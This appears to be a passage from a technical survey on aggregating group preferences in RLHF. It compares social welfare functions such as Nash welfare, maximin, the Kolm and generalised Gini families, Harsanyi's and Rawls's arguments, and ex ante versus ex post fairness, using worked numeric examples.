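A constant added to a group's rewards raises $V_g$ and $d_g$ equally, so it cancels in the gain $V_g - d_g$. The developer still has to choose $d_g$. One option, which *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* mentions, is the group's lowest reward among the available policies. In the example, the lowest values are 4 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, so the gains are (5, 0) under P, (2, 2) under Q and (0, 2.5) under R, and Q has the largest product. If we add a fourth policy worth 4 to group 1 and −9 to group 2, nobody would choose it, but $d_g$ for group 2 falls to −9. The products become 50 for P and 24 for Q, so P now has the largest. The pooled reward model has a similar weakness,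 since its Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives are present.

Sometimes the definition of the values sets the zero. In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the square root of the product of two scores, one for the user and one for the model itself, both built from quantities such as answer quality and length. They preferred the product to a sum partly because it drops to zero if either score does. That reasoning works only when zero has a meaning, which it doesn't in a reward fitted to comparisons.

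### The axioms behind the family

The family is less arbitrary than its formula looks. Cousins lists five standard conditions on a welfare function:

- Monotonicity, a form of the Pareto condition: if one group's value rises and nobody's falls, welfare rises.
- Symmetry: swapping the groups' labels, together with their weights, changes nothing.
- Continuity: tiny changes in the values don't cause jumps in the ranking.
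- Independence of unconcerned groups: if a group gets the same value under two policies, that value has no influence on which of them ranks higher.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying every group's values by the same positive number changes no ranking.

By a theorem of Debreu and Gorman, a rule that satisfies all five must rank policies by a sum of powers or a sum of logarithms. Cousins adds two more conditions (doubling every value doubles welfare, and welfare is 1 when every value is 1), which leave exactly the generalised means. None of these conditions requires a dislike of inequality. That comes from the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, under which moving value from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without changing the total or widening the gap, must not lower welfare. This rules out negative α. With α = −1, for instance, the rule adds up squares, so it ranks (9, 1) above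 (5, 5), by 82 to 50.

Maximin belongs to the family only as a limit, and it violates the strict Pareto condition because it ranks (3, 3) and (9, 3) as equal. Leximin fixes this by comparing the next-lowest values whenever the lowest are tied.

Someone who distrusts the zero of the reward scale can replace one axiom. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* keeps the other conditions but requires that adding a constant to every value, rather than multiplying, should leave the ranking alone. The result is a different family, which economists associate with Kolm:

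$$\mathrm{Agg}_a(r_1,\dots,r_N)=\frac1a\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{a r_i}\Big),\qquad a<0.$$

This family approaches the average as $a$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $a$ goes to −∞. The paper calls the parameter α, so its α = 0 means utilitarian. In the example, the choice changes from P to Q at $a\approx-0.07$ and from Q to R at about −0.86. Adding 10 to every value doesn't change these thresholds, but multiplying every value by 10 divides them by 10, so a developer has to reset $a$ whenever the units change. Adding a constant is also only guaranteed to leave the choice unchanged if all groups share that constant. The paper's appendix writes the axiom with a separate constant for each person, but the family doesn't satisfy this stronger version. For example, at $a=-1$, adding 10 to group 2's values alone changes the choice from R to P. Comparisons don't determine each group's constant, so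 switching families doesn't remove the problem.

The same paper shows that strong inequality aversion can give one rater a lot of power over the result. Its raters report probabilities instead of picking a winner. All but one put 20% on the first answer and 80% on the second, and the last puts 60% on the first. Taking the lowest probability for each answer and rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives the first answer one third. If the last rater exaggerates to 13/15, the first answer gets 60%, as that rater wanted, however many others disagree. Under the geometric average, which corresponds to the utilitarian end of this family, the same exaggeration among 100 raters would move the result by about a quarter of a percentage point.

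### An axiomatic case for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use four axioms to choose a welfare measure for one policy that serves several agents with different rewards, each between 0 and 1 at every step. The axioms are Pareto optimality, symmetry, continuity and a requirement that the ranking of two policies depend only on the ratio of each agent's values under them. Mandal and Gan prove that, if every state offers at least four actions, only Nash welfare (or an increasing function of it) satisfies all four. The minimum of the agents' values fails the Pareto and ratio axioms.

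The theorem depends mostly on the ratio condition. Moving from P to Q cuts group 1's value by a third and triples group 2's, which raises Nash welfare. Under the condition, a move that takes group 1 from 0.9 to 0.6 and group 2 from 100 to 300 must also count as an improvement. Anyone drawn to maximin would reject that, and so has no reason to accept the condition. Ratios also require a true zero, which rewards between 0 and 1 have by assumption but rewards fitted to comparisons lack. The theorem is therefore a good argument for Nash welfare when the values have a natural zero but no common unit, and a weaker one for most language-model training.

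Mandal and Gan also prove that, unless the best attainable minimum is zero, the Nash-optimal policy gives each of $n$ agents at least $1/n$ of what they would get under the maximin policy. The bound is tight. With two groups it guarantees half, which is useful, but with ten only a tenth.

Nash welfare is also harder to learn. In their analysis of a system that learns by trial and error, the welfare lost while learning can grow exponentially with the number of agents under Nash welfare, but not under the minimum. Part of that growth comes from measuring welfare as a product of $n$ values instead of taking the $n$th root. Taking the root gives the geometric mean, which Cousins points out is statistically unstable. If one group's value is 1 and the other's is 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.1. If we mistakenly estimate the second value as 0.0001, the geometric mean falls to 0.01, so an error of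 about 0.01 in one group's value changes welfare by 0.09.

### Weighting groups by rank

The generalised Gini function expresses inequality aversion through rank. It sorts the group values from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest value:

$$G(\pi)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\omega_j V_{(j)}(\pi),\qquad \omega_1\ge\omega_2\ge\dots\ge\omega_n\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\omega_j=1.$$

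Equal weights give the plain average and $\omega_1=1$ gives maximin. In the two-group example, P wins when $\omega_1$ is below 0.6, Q wins between 0.6 and 0.8, and R wins above 0.8. These thresholds don't change if we add 10 to every value or multiply every value by 10. Neither the α family nor the Kolm family has both properties, except at the plain average and maximin, which they share with the Gini function. Adding a constant to one group's values alone can still change the choice, because it can change which group ranks lowest.

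The Gini function does not satisfy independence of unconcerned groups. A group that gets the same value under Q and R can still determine which of them scores higher. Suppose there are three groups, the weights are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and the third group gets the same value under both. If that value is 0, Q scores 1.05 and R scores 0.925, but if it is 10, Q scores 4.15 and R scores 4.225. Mandal and Gan also find that the function fails their ratio condition for any choice of weights. Because the weights depend on rank, splitting a group in two changes the result. In the α family, splitting a group into two identical halves that share its original weight leaves welfare unchanged.

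### Finding a value for α

The axioms rule out negative α but don't determine how large it should be. Philosophers and economists have moral arguments for both ends of the remaining range, which the next section covers. Layard and Oparina instead asked the public. In August 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults. The survey assigned an importance of 100 to raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 10, and asked people to rate the other one-point increases relative to that. The median rating was 80 for moving from 4 to 5 and 49 for moving from 9 to 10. These answers fit an α of 0.48, which selects Q in the example.

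That figure is imprecise. About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and their answers imply an α of about −0.1. Among those who found the questions clear, estimates were between 0.6 and 0.7. The method affects the estimate even more. Layard and Oparina report that studies of income inequality find values of 0.1 to 0.5 when they ask people to approve or reject a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, and 1 to over 3 when they ask people to choose between whole societies. Another recent study offered 300 UK adults gambles over life satisfaction. Its results imply that moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth about 2% to 13% as much as moving someone from 2 to 4, which would need an α of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. These estimates vary enough to support P, Q or, at the very top of the range, R.

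A developer also cannot carry 0.48 over to a reward model. The survey's scale has a fixed bottom and points that people understand, while a reward scale has whatever zero the developer gave it, and the meaning of α changes with that zero. It makes more sense to try several settings and look at what each group gets. Li and colleagues recommend training with a range of values of $q$ in their own objective, then weighing average accuracy against evenness. Their experiments predate the language-model work and used image, text and other standard datasets split across devices. The approach cut the variance in accuracy between devices by 45% on average, while average accuracy stayed the same.

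## Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments for an aggregation rule

The best-known arguments for the two ends of the α scale come from a dispute between the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Both asked which rules a person would choose for a society without knowing their place in it. Harsanyi concluded that the person would maximise average utility, which corresponds to α = 0. Rawls concluded that they would arrange inequalities to benefit the worst-off, which is close to maximin. Harsanyi also proved a theorem that derives a weighted sum of individual utilities without using the thought experiment.

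### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, proposed the thought experiment first. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, that paper only sketches the argument in a few lines. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, reconstruct it from three assumptions:

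- Impartiality: one option is better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of being anyone affected, would prefer it.
- Sympathy: when the observer imagines being someone, they take on that person's tastes and so rank the options as that person does.
- Rationality: the observer obeys expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a number and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

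With $n$ people, the observer has a $1/n$ chance of being each of them, so the observer values an option at $\frac1n\sum_i u_i$, the average of everyone's utilities. In the earlier example of 60 people of type X and 40 of type Y, this average equals the population-weighted sum, so the observer picks policy $a$.

Harsanyi's argument therefore supports weighting groups by population rather than equally. A developer who gives X and Y equal weight is choosing as if half the users were Ys, which changes the choice to $b$.

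The observer also needs to compare being one person with being another. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's doubt that we can know other people's welfare well enough to do this. Reward models have the same problem, because we can't tell from preference comparisons alone whether a point of reward means the same for two groups.

### The aggregation theorem

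Harsanyi's second argument appeared in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It has no observer and no veil. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises as follows:

- Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, of what is better for everyone taken together, obeys it too.
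- If a gamble is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto condition, "ex ante" because it applies to prospects before anyone knows how they turn out.

Harsanyi concludes that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana counts as 1 and a coconut as 0 for each. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut, so an apple is worth 0.8 to her. Bob is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, so a strawberry is worth 0.5 to him. On the overall scale, the outcome scores 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get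 coconuts. Let $w_A$ be the overall score when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and $w_B$ the score when they get the reverse.

An apple is exactly as good for Ann as an 80% chance of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the two prospects are equally good overall by the Pareto condition, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob scores $0.8\,w_A$. Likewise, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob scores $0.5\,w_B$.

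Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Bob his. Each person has a 50% chance of their fruit in both tosses, so the Pareto condition makes the tosses equally good. If $x$ is the score when both get their fruit, expected utility theory gives

$$\tfrac12 x+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac12(0.8\,w_A)+\tfrac12(0.5\,w_B),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=0.8\,w_A+0.5\,w_B.$$

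The theorem is strong because it derives a weighted sum from premises that don't involve addition. But it doesn't determine the weights, which could be 0.5 each, making $x$ equal to 0.65, or 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob. Greaves accepts this criticism of Harsanyi, noting that equal weights need a further assumption that compares people with one another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the assumption that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

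Anyone who maximises Nash welfare or maximin over utilities of this kind has to give up either the Pareto condition or expected utility theory. Suppose one response gives two groups utilities of 9 and 1, a second gives them 1 and 9, and a third gives both 4. A coin toss between the first two has an expected utility of 5 for each group, so both prefer it to the third response. If the developer computes Nash welfare for each response and averages, the toss scores 9 and the third response scores 16, which violates the Pareto condition. If the developer computes Nash welfare from the expected utilities, the toss scores 25 and ranks above the third response, although the third ranks above each of the first two. This violates expected utility theory, because a gamble between two options can't be better than an option that is better than both. Maximin leads to the same two violations.

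### Which premises the critics reject

The economist Peter Diamond (1967) denied that the overall ranking has to obey expected utility theory, because a fair lottery over who receives a benefit can be better than giving it to either person. Other critics reject the Pareto condition. Greaves reports one objection, that people are entitled to their own tastes but their mistaken factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. In alignment, for example, two groups might both favour a model's medical advice because each wrongly believes it will work.

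The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics for the sake of argument but questioned what the utilities measure. The theorem derives them from choices between gambles. They rank outcomes correctly for each person, but a difference of 0.2 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much well-being as a difference of 0.1. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, $\sqrt w$. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has none, they add up to 3.16. The sum of utilities is higher for the equal outcome, even though total well-being is the same. The theorem can therefore be true while utilitarianism, as a claim about well-being, is false.

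Harsanyi thought Sen was only changing the terminology. Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds, arguing that before decision theory, "amounts" of well-being had no single precise meaning, much as "twice the size" of a box could refer to its side length or its volume. Utilities derived from preferences over gambles are one reasonable way to make the phrase precise, so the independent quantity Sen appeals to may not exist.

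That defence doesn't help much in preference training, because the developer has a second quantity, the Bradley–Terry reward, which measures how consistently raters choose. Suppose a rater's rewards for three responses are 0, 1 and 2, which puts the middle response exactly halfway. The same rater might still prefer the middle response for certain to a gamble between the best and the worst, unless the gamble gave at least an 80% chance of the best. On the theorem's scale, the middle response would then be worth 0.8 of the best, not half. The theorem adds up the values derived from gambles and gives no reason to add up Bradley–Terry rewards.

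A policy is a gamble over responses, so this problem affects group values directly. Calling $V_g(\pi)$ the value of a policy to group $g$ assumes that the group ranks policies by expected reward, and pairwise choices between single responses don't test that assumption.

### Rawls's reasons for maximin

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described an "original position" in which people choose principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, talents or idea of a good life. He argued that they would first secure equal basic rights and liberties. They would then accept social and economic inequalities only if these were attached to positions open to all and benefited the least advantaged. The requirement to benefit the least advantaged is the difference principle, which Rawls based on the maximin decision rule.

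Rawls argued that three features make maximin reasonable in the original position, but he did not claim that it is sensible in general. The people there have no usable probabilities for where they will end up. Maximin guarantees a minimum that they find acceptable, so they care little about gaining more. The alternatives could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept, such as losing basic liberties so that others can have more.

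Harsanyi disputed the lack of probabilities, arguing that someone who knows nothing about their future place should treat every place as equally likely. Even if we side with Rawls, maximin isn't the only rule left. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard rules for choosing without probabilities: treating all possibilities as equally likely, maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's criterion. A group's regret is the gap between its value under the shared policy and its value under the policy best for it, and minimax regret makes the largest regret as small as possible. Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes. Suppose a person behind the veil will belong to one of two groups, and the policies are the earlier P = (9, 1), Q = (6, 3) and R = (4, 3.5).

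| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances (average) | 5.00 | 4.50 | 3.75 | P |
| Maximin (lowest value) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 | R |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 2.50 | 3.00 | 5.00 | P |
| Hurwicz, 70% weight on the worst | 3.40 | 3.90 | 3.65 | Q |

Ignorance about one's position is compatible with all three choices, so Rawls needs his other two conditions, which concern what is at stake in the choice.

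Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a person in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome is dying in a plane crash, so maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely the crash. Harsanyi objected that this amounts to acting as if the worst possibility were almost certain.

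His moral examples have the same structure. Two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, because that patient is worse off. In another case, society can spend a surplus on teaching mathematics to a person with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or on training a severely disabled person who would gain almost nothing from it. Maximin again requires helping the person who would gain less.

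Rawls answered in 1974 that the criterion applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, economy and main institutions. He did not intend it for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Harsanyi found it implausible that a fundamental moral principle should hold for large numbers of people and fail for small ones.

The limits Rawls placed on maximin matter whether he or Harsanyi was right about the patients. Manski points out that Harsanyi was concerned with a person's utility as a whole, whereas Rawls applied maximin only to primary goods, the things people need whatever their aims, including income, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls chose primary goods partly to avoid comparing people's satisfaction, which would favor anyone with expensive tastes. A reward model scores how much raters like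 a response, which is closer to satisfaction than to a primary good.

Rawls's three conditions for using maximin don't obviously hold for a chat assistant. The developer usually has some idea of how many users belong to each group, so probabilities are available. The response with the highest minimum reward across groups may still be one that the worst-off group dislikes. And most disagreements about responses, such as those over tone or length, don't involve outcomes that anyone would find intolerable. The conditions fit better where a mistake could harm someone's health or lose them their legal rights, or where people must use a particular system to get a public service. A developer who uses maximin in other cases needs a different argument for it.

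### What people choose behind a veil

Researchers have also tested what people choose behind an artificial veil of ignorance. The most relevant experiments for AI are in Weidinger, McKee and colleagues' *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (*PNAS*, 2023), which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In the main game, each participant harvested trees alongside three computer players. Some players had densely wooded fields and others had sparse ones. Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant, either helping the players in dense fields, which raised the group's total harvest the most, or helping the worst-off players. Some participants knew which field they had, and others chose before finding out.

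Participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew their position, and more often explained their choice in terms of fairness without prompting. When they later learned their position and could change their minds, they were more likely than the others to keep their choice, even when it went against their own interest. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the results. This is a problem for reading Harsanyi's observer as a description of how people reason, because the observer's choice depends only on attitudes to risk.

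The experiment offered only two principles, though. Someone with an α of 1 and a strict follower of maximin might both choose to help the worst-off, so the results don't measure how averse to inequality people are. The participants were also dividing up an AI's labour in a game with a countable harvest, which is a much clearer measure of benefit than a reward score.

*Choosing Justice* (1992), by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, describes earlier experiments in which groups of five people, mostly students, discussed four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. If a group agreed unanimously on a principle, the experimenters paid each member according to a randomly assigned position in a distribution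 that fitted it. More than three quarters of the groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

These results are hard to reconcile with Rawls's prediction, and they also count against a plain average. But the sums of money were modest, so nobody faced the intolerable outcomes on which Rawls's argument depends. The popular principle is not in the α family, because it ignores inequality above the floor. Among P, Q and R, it selects P for floors up to 1, Q for floors above 1 and up to 3, and R for floors above 3 and up to 3.5.

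### How alignment research uses these arguments

*The Sign Estimator* justifies training on users' average utility with Harsanyi's theorem, whose axioms it describes as widely accepted. It acknowledges in a footnote that the theorem requires utilities defined over gambles, while its own are defined over single responses. These are also Bradley–Terry utilities, with one fixed response set to zero for every user. Averaging them may be reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the only reasonable choice.

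Maximin objectives often have even less justification. MaxMin-RLHF refers to the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, but this only names the rule and doesn't show that it suits reward scores.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that reinforcement learning resembles utilitarianism, since both look for the action that maximises some good. He suggests that it will probably be easier to align AI with theories that have this structure than with theories based on rights. This is plausible, but the resemblance doesn't support adding up rewards across people, because a developer can set a training algorithm to maximise the lowest group reward as easily as the average.

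Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, and he considers agreement behind a veil of ignorance as one way to find them. In his account, the veil helps people decide which principles should govern AI, but it doesn't provide a welfare function for scores that a reward model has already learned. He also warns that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken.

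Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject more of the framework. They deny that rational agents must obey expected utility theory, which removes two of the three premises of Harsanyi's theorem. They also argue that people don't always have complete preferences, because some values can't be measured on a single scale. And they point out that alignment methods treat a rater's judgement on one criterion, such as helpfulness, as the rater's overall preference. If a group's raters judged only helpfulness, their group value measures perceived helpfulness, not the welfare that Harsanyi or Rawls wrote about, though perceived helpfulness may still be worth distributing fairly.

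They propose letting the people affected agree on norms for each role an AI system plays, instead of having the system maximise an aggregate of everyone's preferences. These agreements could still include a welfare function. For example, the people affected by a hospital's assistant might agree that it should never serve one of them very badly for the sake of small gains to the others.

### Grounds for an intermediate α

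Harsanyi's theorem can itself support a value between the extremes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that it ties the correct attitude to inequality to the correct attitude to risk. If it is better for a person to have a moderate amount of well-being for sure than a gamble on double or nothing, the person's utility is a concave function of well-being, so it rises more slowly at higher levels. The sum of people's utilities then increases more when a given gain in well-being goes to someone worse off.

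In principle, this gives a way to measure α. Suppose a person faces a coin toss between well-being of 9 and 1. The sum treats inequality between two people as each person treats a gamble, so the sure amount this person finds exactly as good as the toss is policy P's equally distributed equivalent from the previous section. Someone who would accept as little as 4 for sure has an α of 0.5, and someone who would accept as little as 3 has an α of 1. Maximin corresponds to someone who would accept a sure amount barely above 1 instead of the toss.

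The surveys in the previous section suggest a problem with this method, because gambles over life satisfaction implied a much higher α than direct questions about whose gains matter more. Different samples and questions may explain part of the difference. The theorem is also about what attitudes people should have, so survey answers can't refute it. But a developer who wants to infer α from people's attitudes to risk has to explain why those should override their answers about distribution. In this argument, α also applies to the well-being each person ends up with. Applying it to expected group values, as training objectives usually do, needs a different justification.

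Grant, Kajii and colleagues return to Harsanyi's impartial observer and separate two kinds of lottery. An identity lottery determines who the observer will be, and an outcome lottery determines what happens to that person. Harsanyi's conclusion requires the observer to be indifferent between the two kinds, and Grant and colleagues show that this forces the observer to ignore both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk. If the requirement is dropped, the observer can transform each person's expected utility before adding it up. A concave transformation expresses a preference for risks that people face during their lives over risks about who they are born as. Nash welfare over expected utilities is an example, because it adds up their logarithms. Of the arguments in this literature, this one most closely matches the objectives that developers train on, although it still needs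 utilities that are based on gambles and measured on a common scale.

A developer could also ask people directly, as Weidinger and colleagues did, but with more than two options. The ratings already collected for training probably can't replace such a study. Manski shows that rational people choose for themselves as if they didn't care about equity, provided that each person has a negligible effect on the overall distribution and their concern for equity is separate from their own interests. The same people might accept a personal loss for equality when choosing a policy for everyone. A rater who picks the answer they like better is choosing for themselves, so their comparisons are weak evidence of the α they would want for a shared model.

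## Fairness on average or in every answer

A group value is an average over many answers, but a user who sends a prompt gets one answer. Language models usually draw that answer at random, so two people who send the same prompt can get different responses. A developer can therefore apply a welfare function either to the averages or to each answer separately. If $\mathbf r(x,y)$ is the list of all groups' rewards for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the two versions are

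$$W_{\text{ante}}(\pi)=W\big(\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\mathbf r(x,y)]\big),\qquad W_{\text{post}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[W(\mathbf r(x,y))\big].$$

Ex ante welfare is the welfare function applied to the group values. Mongin and Pivato explain that welfare economists use the term "ex post welfare" for judgements made after uncertainty is resolved.

### Why ex post welfare is never higher

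A function $W$ is concave if its value at the midpoint of two lists is at least the average of its values at the two lists. Jensen's inequality extends this to any lottery, so for a concave welfare function

$$\mathbb E\big[W(\mathbf r)\big]\le W\big(\mathbb E[\mathbf r]\big).$$

This is easiest to see for the minimum. In every answer, each group gets at least the lowest reward in the list, so each group's average is at least the average of those lowest rewards. For the utilitarian sum, the two sides are always equal because the sum is linear.

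Unlike the geometric mean, the product isn't concave. For example, a coin toss between utilities of (1, 1) and (3, 3) has an average product of 5, while the product of the average utilities is 4. The product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms are interchangeable as Nash objectives ex ante (applied to average utilities), but not ex post (applied to each answer, then averaged). Suppose one policy's answers have geometric means of 1 and 9 equally often, and another policy's answers always have a geometric mean of 4. The first policy has the higher average geometric mean (5 against 4), but the second has the higher average logarithm (log 4 against log 3).

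Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the two versions rank policies differently. They study agents that receive a list of rewards, one per user. One policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives them (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε), where ε is small. Ex ante, the lottery ranks higher, with a geometric mean of 0.5 against 0.5 − ε. Ex post, the lottery scores 0 because one user always gets nothing, so the sure outcome ranks higher. Fan and colleagues prefer the ex post version because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and evens out only over several.

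This argument is persuasive when ε is small, but an ex post evaluation also ranks a sure (0.01, 0.01) above the lottery, even though both groups prefer the lottery. That violates the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Compromise or coin toss

The responses A, B and C from the first section have the same structure. A gives the second half of the population nothing, and C gives the first half nothing. An even lottery between A and C is worth 1/2 to everyone on average, the same as B, so every ex ante objective scores B and the lottery equally. Ex post, Nash welfare and maximin both give B 1/2 and the lottery 0.

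The KL penalty then breaks the ex ante tie in a way the developer may not want. Suppose the reference model gives each of the three responses a third of the time. It already achieves the highest possible ex ante Nash welfare and the highest possible minimum expected group reward, 1/2, with no penalty, so training leaves it unchanged, and two thirds of its answers still give half the population nothing. If the developer instead uses the lowest group reward in each answer as the training reward, the exact solution with $\beta = 0.1$ gives B about 99% of the time.

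Maximising a plain sum never requires a random policy. For one prompt, the sum equals $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\sum_g w_g r_g(x,y)$, which is an average of the responses' scores and so can't be higher than the best of them. Ex post welfare has the same form, with $W(\mathbf r(x,y))$ as each response's score. Randomising can raise an ex ante concave objective, though, because it makes every weighted average of the available reward lists achievable. If A and C are the only responses, either one alone has a minimum and a geometric mean of 0, while a coin toss between them brings both to 1/2. Randomising doesn't always help. With the earlier policies P, Q and R, no lottery has higher ex ante Nash welfare than Q alone, because Q is already a good compromise.

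Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, for a concave welfare function of expected returns, some random policy does at least as well as the best deterministic one. This result is weak because a deterministic policy is a special case of a random one, but the example with A and C shows that the gain from randomizing can be large. They tested their methods on three simulated tasks, none of which involved a language model: managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering resources on a grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products. Adding random policies generally raised welfare scores, although in the gathering task it also made rewards less even.

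An agent that acts repeatedly can also favor different users in turn. Fan and colleagues apply welfare to the total reward each user collects over an episode, which may include many actions, so the agent can make up for an early loss if it remembers who lost. In one of their examples, one randomly chosen user out of $n$ gets a reward, and the agent then chooses one user to leave out of the next round of rewards. An agent that remembers who got the first reward leaves that user out, and everybody ends up with 1. An agent without memory guesses correctly one time in $n$, and otherwise somebody ends up with 0. A chat assistant that answers separate prompts from strangers usually has no such memory.

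Fan and colleagues also prove that finding the best policy for ex post Nash welfare over episodes is computationally hard, even to approximate closely, whereas the ex ante version is tractable. The difficulty comes from dividing many indivisible rewards among users during an episode. It disappears when welfare is computed for each answer separately, because $W(\mathbf r(x,y))$ is then a single number that ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise.

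### Averaging over prompts

Group values also average over prompts, which allows a policy to offset a group's losses on one subject with gains on another. A developer can apply the welfare function after both averages, after averaging over answers to each prompt, or before any averaging. For a concave function, Jensen's inequality orders the three:

$$\mathbb E_x\mathbb E_y\big[W(\mathbf r)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_x\big[W(\mathbb E_y[\mathbf r])\big]\;\le\;W\big(\mathbb E_x\mathbb E_y[\mathbf r]\big).$$

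Suppose half the prompts are political and half are about coding. Model S answers the political prompts the way group 1 likes and the coding prompts the way group 2 likes, while model T compromises between the two groups on every prompt.

| Model | Political prompts | Coding prompts | Group values | Nash welfare of group values | Nash welfare per prompt, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | (5, 5) | 5 | 4 |
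| T | (4.5, 4.5) | (4.5, 4.5) | (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An objective on group values picks S, even though group 2 loses every political question. This can be a sensible trade if group 1 cares mostly about politics and group 2 mostly about code, because both then do better under S than under T. Parties in a legislature gain in the same way when they concede the issues that matter less to them.

The trade fails if group 2's members don't write code. Zhong and colleagues define every party's value over one shared distribution of prompts, so coding answers count towards a group's value even if its members never ask for them. If 90% of group 2's prompts are political, its members average 2.6 under S and 4.5 under T. Averaging each group's rewards over the prompts its own members send would correct this for the group, but not for a member who asks only about politics.

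Applying the welfare function to each prompt separately rules out such trades, but it depends more on the reward scale. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 6 to group 2's reward for every response to political prompts doesn't change any comparison. But it changes (8, 2) to (8, 8), which makes model S look perfectly fair on politics. An ex ante objective needs one arbitrary constant per group, while a prompt-by-prompt or ex post objective needs one per group for every prompt.

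### The dispute over timing

*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes the standard example in the debate among philosophers and economists about lotteries, which comes from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). A government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. If giving it to either person is equally good, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first. Diamond thought the toss was fairer. Ex ante Nash welfare is also higher for the toss (1/2) than for the direct gift (0), whereas ex post Nash welfare is 0 for both.

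Harsanyi, whose aggregation theorem assumes that society obeys expected utility theory, replied in 1975 with two objections that Epstein and Segal discuss. First, if a coin toss makes the allocation fairer, then by the same reasoning it seems that society should toss again after each result, without end. Second, talents are already distributed by a lottery of birth, and few people would want the state to reshuffle everyone's genes at random to make the distribution fairer.

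Epstein and Segal answer the first objection by counting the toss as part of the history. Both people had an equal chance, one of them won, and their claims are no longer equal. They say the same about genes, where nature has already randomised and another lottery need not improve anything. If they are right, society can't simply reapply its welfare function after each event, as another of their examples shows. Two people share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health. Health is worth 10 to either of them, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. If society maximises the product of expected utilities, it tosses a coin for the health and gives each person one unit of money, so each expects 7. After the toss, an equal split of the money gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24, while giving the loser both units gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A society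 that reapplied its welfare function at this point would therefore break its plan and give the loser all the money. If it had announced that arrangement in advance, each person would have expected only 6.5.

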